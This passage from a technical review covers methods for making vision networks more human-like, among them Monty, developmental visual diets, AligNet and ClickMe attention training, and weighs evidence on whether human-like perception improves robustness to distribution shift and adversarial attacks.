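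Monty can also use its candidate objects to direct its sensor. If the two best candidates are a mug and a soup can, it moves the sensor to where the mug's handle should be. This raised accuracy only from 95.6% to 96.4%, because the sensor already followed edges and curves on the surface.

Several modules, each with its own sensor patch, can combine their hypotheses by voting. Each module sends its hypotheses to the others after adjusting the locations for the distance between the sensors. If two modules both identify a mug, their hypotheses reinforce each other only if the mug's location and orientation also match. Voting greatly reduced the number of movements Monty needed and left accuracy about the same.

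Leadholm and colleagues trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, each in 14 rotations, and tested it under increasingly difficult conditions.

| Test | Objects recognised | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noisy sensor | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noisy sensor and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

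Monty had trained without noise or changed colours, so these are real distribution shifts. The new rotations are a milder test because the 14 training views already covered every side of each object.

Monty also learned from few views. After one view of each object, it recognised about 50% of them in new rotations, compared with 1.3% by guessing. After eight views, it recognised 88%. A vision transformer trained from scratch recognised about 30% after one view and remained much less accurate than Monty with more views. A transformer already trained on 14 million photographs named the objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at estimating their rotation.

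The comparison has some weaknesses. To give both systems the same data, the researchers trained the transformers without the altered copies of images that engineers normally add. They also didn't test the transformers with noise or blue surfaces, so there is no evidence that Monty handles those better.

Training the pretrained transformer took about 528 million times as much computation as training Monty. Most of that went into pretraining on the 14 million photographs, and engineers can reuse the result for other tasks. A clearer advantage is that Monty could learn the 77 objects one after another with little forgetting, while the transformer lost most of what it had learned. Monty keeps a separate model of each object, much as Achler's network keeps a separate list of features for each class. However, this means recognition takes more computation with each additional object.

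The simulated objects limit what these results show about distribution shift. Each one appeared alone, with nothing in front of it and no background that could act as a shortcut. Monty also had exact depth readings, which are missing from ordinary photographs such as ObjectNet's pictures of household objects at odd angles. It learned 77 particular objects, so recognising a familiar mug from a new angle doesn't show that it would recognise a different one. The tests also included nothing that bends or moves. A reference frame suits a rigid mug very well, but it is much less clear what it would store for a cat or for a tumour on a tissue slide.

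## Training with human-like visual experience and human judgements

Capsules, slots and reference frames all need a special kind of network. Researchers can also make a standard network, such as a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, perceive more like people by changing how they train it. Some train it on images that resemble what people see as they grow up, while others train it on people's judgements about images.

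### Starting with poor eyesight

Newborns have blurred vision, can't see faint contrasts, and have little sense of colour. Some developmental scientists think this is useful, because a child who can't see fine detail has to learn from the overall layout of things. They point to children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble perceiving how the parts of a face are arranged, even after surgery. But these children also had hardly any useful vision in their first months, so the evidence is indirect.

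In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on neural networks. They collected published measurements of acuity, colour sensitivity and contrast sensitivity from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. During training, a program gives the network a simulated age and degrades each image to match eyesight at that age. They call this the developmental visual diet, or DVD.

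For acuity, the program blurs the image with a standard deviation of

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w/(100 · x) pixels,

where w is the width of the image and x is the acuity. An acuity of 20/600, roughly a newborn's, means that someone has to stand 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight can make out from 600. In an image 224 pixels wide, that gives a blur of about 9 pixels. Normal adult sight, 20/20, gives 0.3 pixels, which is hardly visible. For colour, the program mixes the image with a grey copy of itself and increases the share of the coloured one with age.

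Contrast is more complicated. Any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations, some much stronger than others. The program removes every pattern whose power is below

T = P_max · β(1 − C)/max(t/λ, 1),

where P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, t is the age in months, C is contrast sensitivity at that age as a share of its adult level, and β and λ are constants. With β = 0.0001 and λ = 150, a child under 150 months old with 40% of adult sensitivity loses every pattern with less than 0.00006 of the strongest one's power. When C reaches 1 the threshold is zero, and nothing is lost.

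Lu and colleagues kept three versions: DVD-S favours shape, DVD-P favours accuracy, and DVD-B is a compromise between them. With each pass through the training images, the simulated age increases by one month for DVD-S, two for DVD-B and four for DVD-P, so DVD-S trains longest on poor images. Lu and colleagues tested all the networks on images in full detail.

### Shape bias and its price

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 62.99%. DVD-S raised the shape bias to 90%, a little above that of children aged four to six. DVD-B reached 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-P reached 70% and raised accuracy to 65.03%.

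So training with moderately blurred, degraded vision doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The two-point gain may be partly luck, since each figure comes from a single trained network, and on a smaller dataset DVD-P was only about as accurate as ordinary training. It is harder to say how much accuracy DVD-S loses, because Lu and colleagues show its accuracy only on a graph. They chose it from the end of the range where shape bias was highest and accuracy was lower.

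They also describe their result as the strongest reliance on shape reported to date, a claim that was still in the paper after its revision in March 2026. It holds for the models in their own comparison. But Jaini and colleagues had reported between 92% and 99% for three image generators in 2023, all above the 90% on ecoset. The best DVD figure, 94% on the smaller dataset, is still below Imagen's 99%. (The DVD figures are medians over 16 categories, so the comparison is slightly rough.)

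The result is impressive even without the record, because the DVD networks relied mostly on shape even though they had all the texture available in the test. Imagen, by contrast, shrinks every picture and so loses much of the texture. The method also worked on eight other network designs, including vision transformers.

### Contrast and order

Most earlier work on simulated infant vision used blur. Lu and colleagues trained a network on every combination of blur, weak colour and reduced contrast sensitivity to find out what each contributes. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 41%, and blur with weak colour gave 44%. Reduced contrast sensitivity alone gave 73%, not far from the 85% they got with all three.

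The proposed explanation is that strong patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones are mostly texture. Blur removes fine patterns whether they are strong or weak, but the contrast threshold keeps the strong ones.

The biology is less essential than it sounds. The threshold applies to the whole image at once, which is not how an infant's eye works, and Lu and colleagues call it an approximation. Smoother and more realistic versions gave similar results. An engineer trying to weaken texture could have arrived at the same filter without studying infant vision.

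The effect of image order more plausibly comes from development. Lu and colleagues trained networks on the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. From a simulated age of about 20 months onwards, these networks had a lower shape bias, averaged over three training runs, than networks trained in the normal order. Varied images therefore don't explain the whole benefit, and some of it comes from having poor vision first. The comparison covered only shape bias, so it doesn't show whether order also affects accuracy on damaged images.

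### Hidden shapes, bad weather and attacks

IllusionBench is a better test of whether a network puts an object's parts together, which the usual shape-bias test doesn't show. Each of its 6,874 images shows a scene whose elements together form one of 16 shapes. For example, the buildings of a medieval village might be arranged in the shape of a cat, though no single building looks like part of a cat.

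An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.71% of the images, compared with 16.43% for DVD-P and 36.21% for DVD-S, both trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on images with swapped textures did so in only 14.32%, even though it scores well on the usual shape-bias test. The visual diet therefore seems to teach something about overall shape that the usual test doesn't measure, although DVD-S still failed on nearly two thirds of the images.

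Large commercial models also scored low, with 21.24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15.17% for GPT-4o, but these scores are less informative. Lu and colleagues write that they told the models to look for the shape, yet the instruction in their methods section asks only for the most likely ImageNet class. A model that detected the cat could still reasonably answer "village" if it gave more weight to the scene.

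They then tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of image damage. When the damage was severe, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur, and weather such as rain and snow, and three to four times as accurate on images with problems such as pixelation or missing pixels. The blur results are the least surprising, since the network had trained on blurred images but not on noise or rain. DVD-B is less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images, so a general improvement can't explain its lead on damaged ones. DVD-P also beat the ordinary network on every kind of damage.

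Lu and colleagues did not compare the diet with a strong alternative such as PRIME, which had helped far more with corrupted images than the simulated retina and V1 did. They did compare it with training on attacked images, which took 4.62 times as long and did worse on most kinds of corruption.

Under the most effective of the deliberate attacks, the diet raised accuracy from 11% to 39%. The attack was very weak, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 of the full brightness range, or about a quarter of one step on a 255-step scale. VOneNet's protection against attacks of this strength almost disappeared when the attacks were stronger. Networks trained on attacked images also held up well against the weak attacks, so the diet's advantage is mainly on noise and other ordinary damage.

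### Learning from a baby's camera

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar visual diet on networks that learn without labels. They used images that go from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour in five stages. They left out contrast sensitivity but added continuity over time by training the network to give similar outputs for neighbouring video frames, which usually show the same object from slightly different angles.

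Their controls for order are more thorough. They measured corruption error, where lower is better. Going from grey to colour gave an error of 84.8, compared with 87.3 for the same stages in random order, 90.8 for full colour throughout, and 94.1 for going from colour to grey. A network that ends its training on nearly grey images may be badly prepared for coloured ones, which would explain part of the colour-to-grey error, but not why starting with grey is better than using full colour throughout.

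For a more realistic test, they used about 35,000 frames from a head-mounted camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The first 30% of training used the infant diet and the rest was the usual kind, with neighbouring frames matched throughout. They tried this with two network designs and two methods of learning without labels, SimCLR and DINO. The table gives the results on ImageNet photographs.

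| Method and network | Corruption error, usual training | Corruption error, infant diet | Shape bias, usual training | Shape bias, infant diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 77.0 | 71.5 | 19.8% | 29.1% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 71.3 | 64.8 | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| DINO, transformer | 70.2 | 70.3 | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| DINO, ResNet | 77.4 | 66.7 | 19.3% | 24.0% |

Cai and colleagues' description of these shape biases as human-like is hard to accept, because people score about 96%. The test also used only three classes. But the low figures fit well with Lu and colleagues' finding that training with blur and weak colour, but without reduced contrast, produced a shape bias of only 44%. Three of the four networks still became clearly more robust to corruption, so a network can evidently gain robustness without starting to rely mostly on shape.

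Order may not be the only thing that helped in the camera experiment, because the shuffled version, as Cai and colleagues describe it, went on to the usual training without matching neighbouring frames. The simpler colour experiment is better evidence that order matters.

They also report that a network trained on the diet behaved like a one-year-old on the visual cliff, a glass platform that appears to have a drop on one side. The network correctly judged which side was nearer in all three simulated scenes, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

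### Picking the odd one out

People also know how things are related, and a network can learn these relations directly from people's answers. Psychologists often measure this knowledge with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least well with the others. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on features like background colour and texture.

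A network can do this task by comparing the lists of numbers it produces for the images, much as CLIP compares images with captions. If S is the similarity of two images, the probability that images i and j are the closest pair is

p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)],

and the remaining image, k, is the odd one out. If the fox and the cat have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs have 1, the network picks the starfish with a probability of 79%.

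In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used such judgements to train networks. They started from THINGS, a dataset with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about only 1,854 images. Models trained directly on these answers overfitted and usually got worse at recognising ImageNet photographs from one example per class.

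They got around this in three steps:

1. They took SigLIP, a large model trained on images and text much like CLIP, and left its weights alone. They fitted only a linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, of its output, so that its odd-one-out choices would match people's. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, so the model didn't lose what it already knew. This is the teacher.
2. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters with the teacher's help and drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher then gave a probability for each possible answer. The result is a synthetic dataset called AligNet.
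3. They trained other models, the students, to give the same probabilities.

The probabilities matter because people often disagree, and a student should learn which cases are unclear. The loss for one triplet is

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. If the teacher gives 80%, 10% and 10% and the student 40%, 30% and 30%, the loss is about 0.33. It is zero when they agree exactly. A second penalty keeps the student's weights close to where they started.

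### How much the human judgements contribute

The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and the highest achievable score is about 67% because people don't always agree with each other. Muttenthaler and colleagues then collected new judgements from 473 people to test the students. The students improved most on triplets from three very different categories, where they agreed with the majority more often than a typical person, who did so 62% of the time.

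The students might have learned this from SigLIP rather than from people. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had no human data, which they describe in the preprint of the same title (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024). The table shows agreement with people on the triplets from different categories.

| Student | Before | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
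|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| Smaller SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

The human judgements contributed to the gain, and for DINOv2 they account for all of it. After training, the students also tended to be unsure about the same triplets as people. The correlation between their uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

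On practical tasks, by contrast, the students improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset when given one labelled example per class, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at classifying pet breeds. But the teacher without human data produced most of this improvement too, so much of the apparent benefit of human-like perception comes from learning from a strong model. Adding the human judgements helped further in 80 of 110 cases, usually by a small amount.

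### AligNet on shifted data

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested subpopulation shift with BREEDS, where a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. Every student did better after training on AligNet. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that people recognise but models tend to get wrong, the students gained 5.6 points on average and 9.5 at most.

The BREEDS result is less surprising than it seems, because BREEDS and AligNet's triplets both use images from ImageNet. Before a student network is tested, it has already learned from the teacher that poodles and Dalmatians belong together. A network trained from random weights on AligNet alone did about as well as the others on two of the four BREEDS tests, which suggests that the training and the test are closely related.

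The gains were small on tests where the images themselves change. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 points on drawings and other renditions, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. For the newer SigLIP 2, training on AligNet made little difference to accuracy on these tests or reduced it somewhat. Training a network to represent a lizard as more like a dog than a leaf won't help much if the network can't detect the lizard through the noise. AligNet and the visual diet therefore address different problems, and an engineer could use both.

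### Looking where people look

In an earlier project, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) trained networks on data about which parts of a picture people use to recognise an object. The data came from an online game called ClickMe, in which a player uncovers parts of a picture to help a partner, which is a neural network, recognise the object as fast as possible. Averaging over players gives a map of the parts people consider important, such as the blade of a shovel or, for animals, mostly the face. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet images.

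For each of 84 networks, Fel and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the network's answer. They compared the resulting maps with the human ones, on a scale where 100% means that a network matches people as well as people match one another. The closest match scored 38%. More accurate networks scored lower, and the most accurate, at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%. The trend also appeared in an experiment where 199 people saw partly hidden pictures for 0.4 seconds and had to decide whether they showed an animal. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates these findings and distinguishes where people find important features, which is all the ClickMe maps record, from how they combine those features into a decision.

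However, the scale is flawed because people tend to click near the centre of an image. A single average map, used for every picture, scored higher than half of the networks, so a low score may partly mean that a network doesn't favour the centre.

To bring networks closer to people, Fel and colleagues added a term to the usual classification loss:

λ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖.

Here, g is the network's map and φ is the human one. Pᵢ shrinks a map to one of several sizes, so the maps must match in both outline and detail. The function z puts both maps on the same scale, and the plus sign means that only the more important areas count. The networks trained this way matched people better than any of the others. They were also more accurate than the same designs with ordinary training, so the trade-off between accuracy and human-like attention isn't inevitable.

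This method targets shortcuts more directly than the other two. If the human map covers the cow, a network that depends on the grass is penalized on every training image. Higher accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show that the method works, because grass is a good cue for cows there, but higher accuracy on images of cows on sand would.

### What each method needs from people

The visual diet needs the least data. Three published curves are enough, and they apply to any set of images. Cai and colleagues needed videos but no labels for the main part of the training.

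AligNet needs millions of human judgements, but these already exist, and its teacher model can extend them to any number of new photographs. This works as long as the teacher represents those photographs well. Using it to judge tissue slides would be risky, because the human judgements covered subjects such as foxes and starfish and contain no information about tumours. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgement has flaws and may vary between cultures, so perfect agreement with it isn't always desirable.

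Attention maps take the most work to collect, because each map applies to only one image. For chest X-rays, radiologists would have to mark thousands of images, and they might also miss a useful sign that no radiologist knows about. *Monkey upload* describes a method that needs no human answers because it trains a network to match activity in the macaque visual system, but such recordings are hardly easier to get.

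### Whether training can replace a new design

DVD-S is strong evidence against Kayyam's claim that only a new design can stop convolutional networks from preferring texture. It is an ordinary ResNet-50 without feedback, fixed filters or capsules, and changing its training images raised its shape bias from 34% to 90%. The simulated retina and V1 in EVNet raised a ResNet-50's shape bias only to 49%. EVNet was trained on ImageNet and DVD-S on ecoset, but the difference in shape bias is large. Changing the training images also doesn't slow down the finished network.

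The order of the training images can give a network an inductive bias that isn't built into its design. This doesn't prove that design is unimportant, and a network that combined a better design with better training experience might recognize the hidden shapes that DVD-S missed.

Muttenthaler and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about hierarchies. After training on AligNet, their models place two poodles close together, a poodle and an owl further apart, and an owl and a truck further still, although the networks were given neither this hierarchy nor the categories. This is a hierarchy of kinds, whereas capsules and GLOM were meant to represent a hierarchy of parts, such as a nose within a face. People's comparisons of whole objects provide very little information about how parts are arranged, such as where the handle goes on a mug.

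## Whether perceiving like people makes a network more reliable

Training on degraded images or human judgements can make a network both more human-like and more robust, but these may be separate effects of the same training. Finding out whether one causes the other requires a measure of human-likeness that doesn't depend on accuracy.

### Comparing mistakes

Error consistency, κ, compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance, given their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, halfway between 68% and 100%, κ is 0.5.

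A network that is much more accurate than people can't get a high κ, however it works. Suppose people are right on 70% of a set of difficult images and a network is right on 95%. Even if people also fail on every image the network gets wrong, the two agree on only 75%. They would agree on 68% by chance, so κ is at most about 0.22.

κ also ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, that counts as agreement. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore add a second measure, misclassification agreement. It covers only the images that both observers got wrong, and measures how often they gave the same wrong label, again beyond chance.

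### Predicting the activity of neurons

Brain-Score is a public set of tests that compares networks with both brains and behaviour. Its neural tests use recordings from the visual areas of monkeys. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Researchers give the network the images that the monkey saw and record the activity of one layer. They then fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the layer's units, and test it on images left out of the fitting.

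The result is a correlation between predicted and actual responses. Because neurons are noisy, even a perfect model would fall short of 1, so Linsley and colleagues divide each network's correlation by the highest achievable one. If a network reaches 0.45 and the highest achievable correlation is 0.75, its score is 0.6.

A high score shows that the layer contains enough information to reconstruct much of the neurons' activity with a simple formula. It doesn't show that the network arrived at this information as the brain does, or that it uses the information to recognise anything. Much of the match also comes from the fitting. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021) compared very different networks with brain scans of people. Fitting improved the match by 124%, and afterwards all the networks matched the scans well, so a good match is weak evidence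 that any one of them works like the brain.

Networks that predict brain activity equally well may also be predicting different parts of it. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used scans of eight people who had all seen the same 515 photographs. They split the activity of each visual area into independent patterns that recurred when the person saw a photograph again, then checked which patterns a network could predict. Sometimes a trained network and one with random weights had similar overall scores but predicted different patterns.

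### The case against benchmark scores

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that neither kind of score shows how a network recognises objects. They point out that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in entirely different ways.

The images make this problem worse because faces resemble one another in colour and texture as well as shape. A network that detects the texture of skin could therefore predict the activity of neurons that respond to the shape of a face. To separate shape from texture, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other fixed, for example by comparing photographs with line drawings of the same objects.

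Some of the data in Brain-Score come from such experiments, including Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of people and networks on 17 sets of altered images. But Brain-Score averages the results over all the sets, which hides the differences the experiments were designed to reveal. Bowers and colleagues also argue that current networks explain almost no findings from the psychology of vision. They want researchers to judge models by whether they reproduce the results of controlled experiments.

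The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published replies alongside the article. James DiCarlo, who helped develop Brain-Score, and his colleagues objected that the critics had offered no better model, and said Brain-Score was adding new comparisons with people. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists' models can't identify objects in photographs. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses about vision. On this view, the failures of today's networks are evidence against those networks, not the whole approach.

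Both replies are good reasons to keep working with neural networks, but neither justifies inferring from a high average score that a network sees as people do, which is the inference that matters for reliability. A network that predicted the responses of face neurons from skin texture would fail on silhouettes, however high its score.

### Mild and severe distortions

Averaging also mixes easy images with nearly impossible ones. Xu and colleagues reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets and sorted the distortions by how hard they are for people. This puts blur and noise, which have no common unit, on the same scale. They first convert each accuracy a into log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), and then calculate

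Δ = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / s,

where s is the standard deviation on undistorted images. People were right on about 89% of undistorted images, which gives log-odds of 2.14, and s was 0.28. A distortion that lowers their accuracy to 70% has log-odds of 0.85, so its Δ is about −4.6.

The distortions fell into four groups. The easiest was only slightly harder than undistorted images. In the most extreme group people could only guess, so Xu and colleagues left it out of their comparison. They compared people's errors with those of 31 networks on the mild and severe groups in between.

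Under mild distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate on clear images. Under severe distortions, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell close to zero for blur and uniform noise. Models trained on images and text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like, but no network resembled people as much as people resembled one another.

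An engineer who chose the most human-like network on slightly blurred pictures could therefore get one whose mistakes in thick fog are unlike a person's. We can't tell from the study whether design or training is responsible, because the networks trained with text had also seen far more images.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured how much more often one category is mistaken for another than the reverse. For example, if a network calls 20% of bears dogs but only 2% of dogs bears, the difference is 18 percentage points. They calculated this difference for all 120 pairs of 16 categories, using images with 12 kinds of distortion.

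People showed a difference in 71% of the pairs, averaging about 4 points, while networks showed one in 54%, averaging 14 points. The networks tended to give the same few answers for distorted images, whereas people's confusions were weaker and more evenly spread. The percentages include any difference, however small, so random slips may account for some of the spread in people's confusions.

Networks trained on single distortions or on mixtures of noise had weaker preferences. Their average difference fell to about 3 points, slightly below the human figure, but they still showed differences in only 50–58% of the pairs. The training made these networks more reliable, and they were more accurate than people on the distorted images, but their mistakes did not follow the human pattern.

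In simulations, Caglar and colleagues found that the two patterns of confusion have opposite effects on how performance declines, even when accuracy is equal. But in data from real networks and people, accuracy largely explained the link between the overall size of these imbalances in confusion and how well a system generalised. The pattern of confusions gives information about how a network works, but so far it adds little beyond accuracy for predicting reliability.

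### An illusion that networks lack

The motion aftereffect, a visual illusion, provides the kind of controlled experiment that Bowers and colleagues ask for. After people watch something move steadily in one direction, a still object appears slightly shifted the other way. The object's image stays the same, so any change in its apparent position must come from the observer.

In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) studied the effect at York University in Toronto with 79 people, two macaques and nine networks. Twenty-two people watched stripes drift right for 30 seconds, and another 22 watched them drift left. Each of them then saw 40 pictures for a tenth of a second each, with three more seconds of stripes before every picture, and clicked where the object had been. The other 35 did the same task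 without stripes.

Compared with the group that saw no stripes, people clicked 0.20 degrees further left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees further right after leftward motion. The larger shift is about a tenth of a thumb's width at arm's length.

The researchers fitted a formula that estimates an object's position from activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, then applied it to activity recorded after the stripes. The estimated position shifted 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion. After leftward motion, it shifted 0.14 degrees to the right, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The evidence that monkey cortex follows the illusion therefore comes mostly from one direction of motion in two animals.

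An ordinary feedforward network can't reproduce the illusion, because it keeps no trace of earlier images. The researchers therefore made the units in five such networks respond less and less over time, as the monkeys' neurons had. They also tested a video network and a network with feedback. In all seven, the positions after leftward and rightward motion differed by less than 0.02 degrees, compared with 0.33 degrees for people.

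The effect did appear when the researchers altered three networks' features with a formula derived from the monkey recordings. But those recordings already contained the shift, so this shows only that the features can represent it. Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest networks that link motion and shape processing and adjust to what they have just seen, but did not build or test any.

Kohitij Kar, the senior researcher, hopes such findings will help build better, more brain-like systems, as Neuroscience News reports in *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026). Nautilus points out that the study doesn't show that adding the illusion would improve a network's performance. The illusion would have made the networks slightly worse at the task, since the object had not moved.

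### Does resemblance cause robustness?

If human-like networks are also more robust, a third factor such as broader training data could cause both traits. A better test is to make a network more brain-like and see whether it becomes more robust.

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained networks to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques while still recognising objects accurately. The networks that best matched recordings from other animals also made more human-like errors, and the training made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. These gains carried over to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of objects missing from the recordings.

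This is the best evidence for a causal link, since the researchers directly changed how closely the networks resembled the monkeys' cortex. But the benefit didn't extend to objects the monkeys hadn't been shown, as it should have if copying the cortex had given the networks a generally better way of seeing. This is a serious limitation. A hospital, for example, could not expect recordings of monkeys looking at cars and faces to make a tumour classifier safer.

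Other attempts to make networks more brain-like or human-like are harder to interpret. VOneNet's simulated V1 improved resistance to attacks, but most of the gain depended on added noise, which hardly changed how well the network predicted V1. With AligNet, a teacher without any human data produced most of the improvement on practical tasks.

Comparisons across many networks show only a weak link between perceiving like people and reliability. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) scored 118 networks on 106 Brain-Score tests and attacked them with changes of at most one brightness step out of 255. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant link with accuracy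 under the stronger ones.

Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, including those that measure whether a network relies on shape or texture. This fits the view that particular human traits help against particular problems, while a general score for human-likeness mixes useful traits with irrelevant ones. However, the study covers only attacks, and a network's resistance to attacks poorly predicts how well it will do on images from a new camera.

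*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports a more favourable result: networks whose internal representations agree with human judgements tend to learn better from a few examples and to be less vulnerable to attacks and distribution shift. But the relationship is U-shaped, with networks in moderate agreement doing worst, so making a network that agrees little with humans slightly more human-like could worsen its performance.

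### Robust networks that disagree with people

If robustness depended on human-like perception, the most robust networks should agree with people about what an image shows. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four ImageNet classifiers that had trained on attacked images. They used an image generator to produce pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For each picture, a search program looked for the generator input that minimised

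L = −log f₁(A) − log f₂(B),

where f₁(A) is the probability that the first classifier gives to class A and f₂(B) is the probability that the second gives to class B. L is close to zero only if one classifier is almost sure that the picture shows, say, a lion and the other is almost sure that it shows a race car.

The researchers made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture. The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time; guessing would match them 50% of the time. Each person's choice matched the majority choice of the others who saw the same picture about 85–87% of the time.

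The classifiers' figures are weaker evidence against them than they look, because the average for the four had to be 50%. On every picture, the two classifiers gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with any given person. One classifier could still have agreed with people far more often than the others, but none did, so the result shows that all four were about equally far from people.

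The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, greater resistance to attacks was not associated with greater agreement with people. Training on attacked images keeps a network's answer stable when an ordinary photograph changes very slightly, but it gives no direct guidance about strange pictures that are very unlike any photograph, and people still mostly agree about those.

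There is some evidence that robust training brings networks closer to people than ordinary training does. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with small images on which a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed. People tended to agree with the robust network. A network can therefore become more humanlike as it becomes more robust, but even one of the most robust networks available can still be far from perceiving like people.

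Resemblance can also increase while reliability falls, as it did when researchers blurred CLIP's test images or removed EVNet's colour pathway.

Computer vision has improved without networks becoming more like the brain. Linsley and colleagues tested 135 networks on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the worse it tended to predict the neurons' responses. Training on more data, learning without labels and training on images altered to fool the network did not remove this trade-off. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are usually also more accurate on photographs that differ from their training data, so networks probably became more reliable on such photographs over time while becoming worse models of this part of the brain.

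The trade-off isn't inevitable. Linsley and colleagues tested six networks trained on human attention maps from the ClickMe game, and these predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others. The evidence is fairly narrow, since each monkey saw only 14 images and the electrodes were in areas chosen for their response to faces. But it suggests that how networks are trained matters more than their design for how well they match the brain.

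### Mistakes that a machine need not copy

People also make perceptual errors, and a network that imitated them perfectly would make the same ones. A face-recognition network would work better without the other-race effect, as would a robot that picks up parts from a moving belt without the motion aftereffect. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules. One set of scans included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report seeing it.

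Even the brain may not resist tiny, deliberate changes much better than current networks do. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) introduced a way to measure how sensitive neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex are to such changes. It did not find the neurons clearly more robust than the networks.

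People can anticipate human-like mistakes more easily, which is one practical advantage that Xu and colleagues mention. A driver may know to be careful if the car's camera works poorly in the same fog that makes it hard for the driver to see. Some systems, such as a program that designs warning displays, also have to predict what people will misperceive. But a network can predict a person's mistake without making it, just as a psychologist who knows about an illusion can still measure the object's true position with a ruler.

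When a person and a network check each other's work, similar mistakes are a disadvantage. Suppose a radiologist and a network each read 90% of X-rays correctly. If their errors are unrelated, κ is 0, they agree on 82% of the X-rays, and both are wrong on 1%. If the network is more human-like and κ is 0.5, they agree on 91% and both are wrong on 5.5%, more than five times as many, even though the network is just as accurate on its own.
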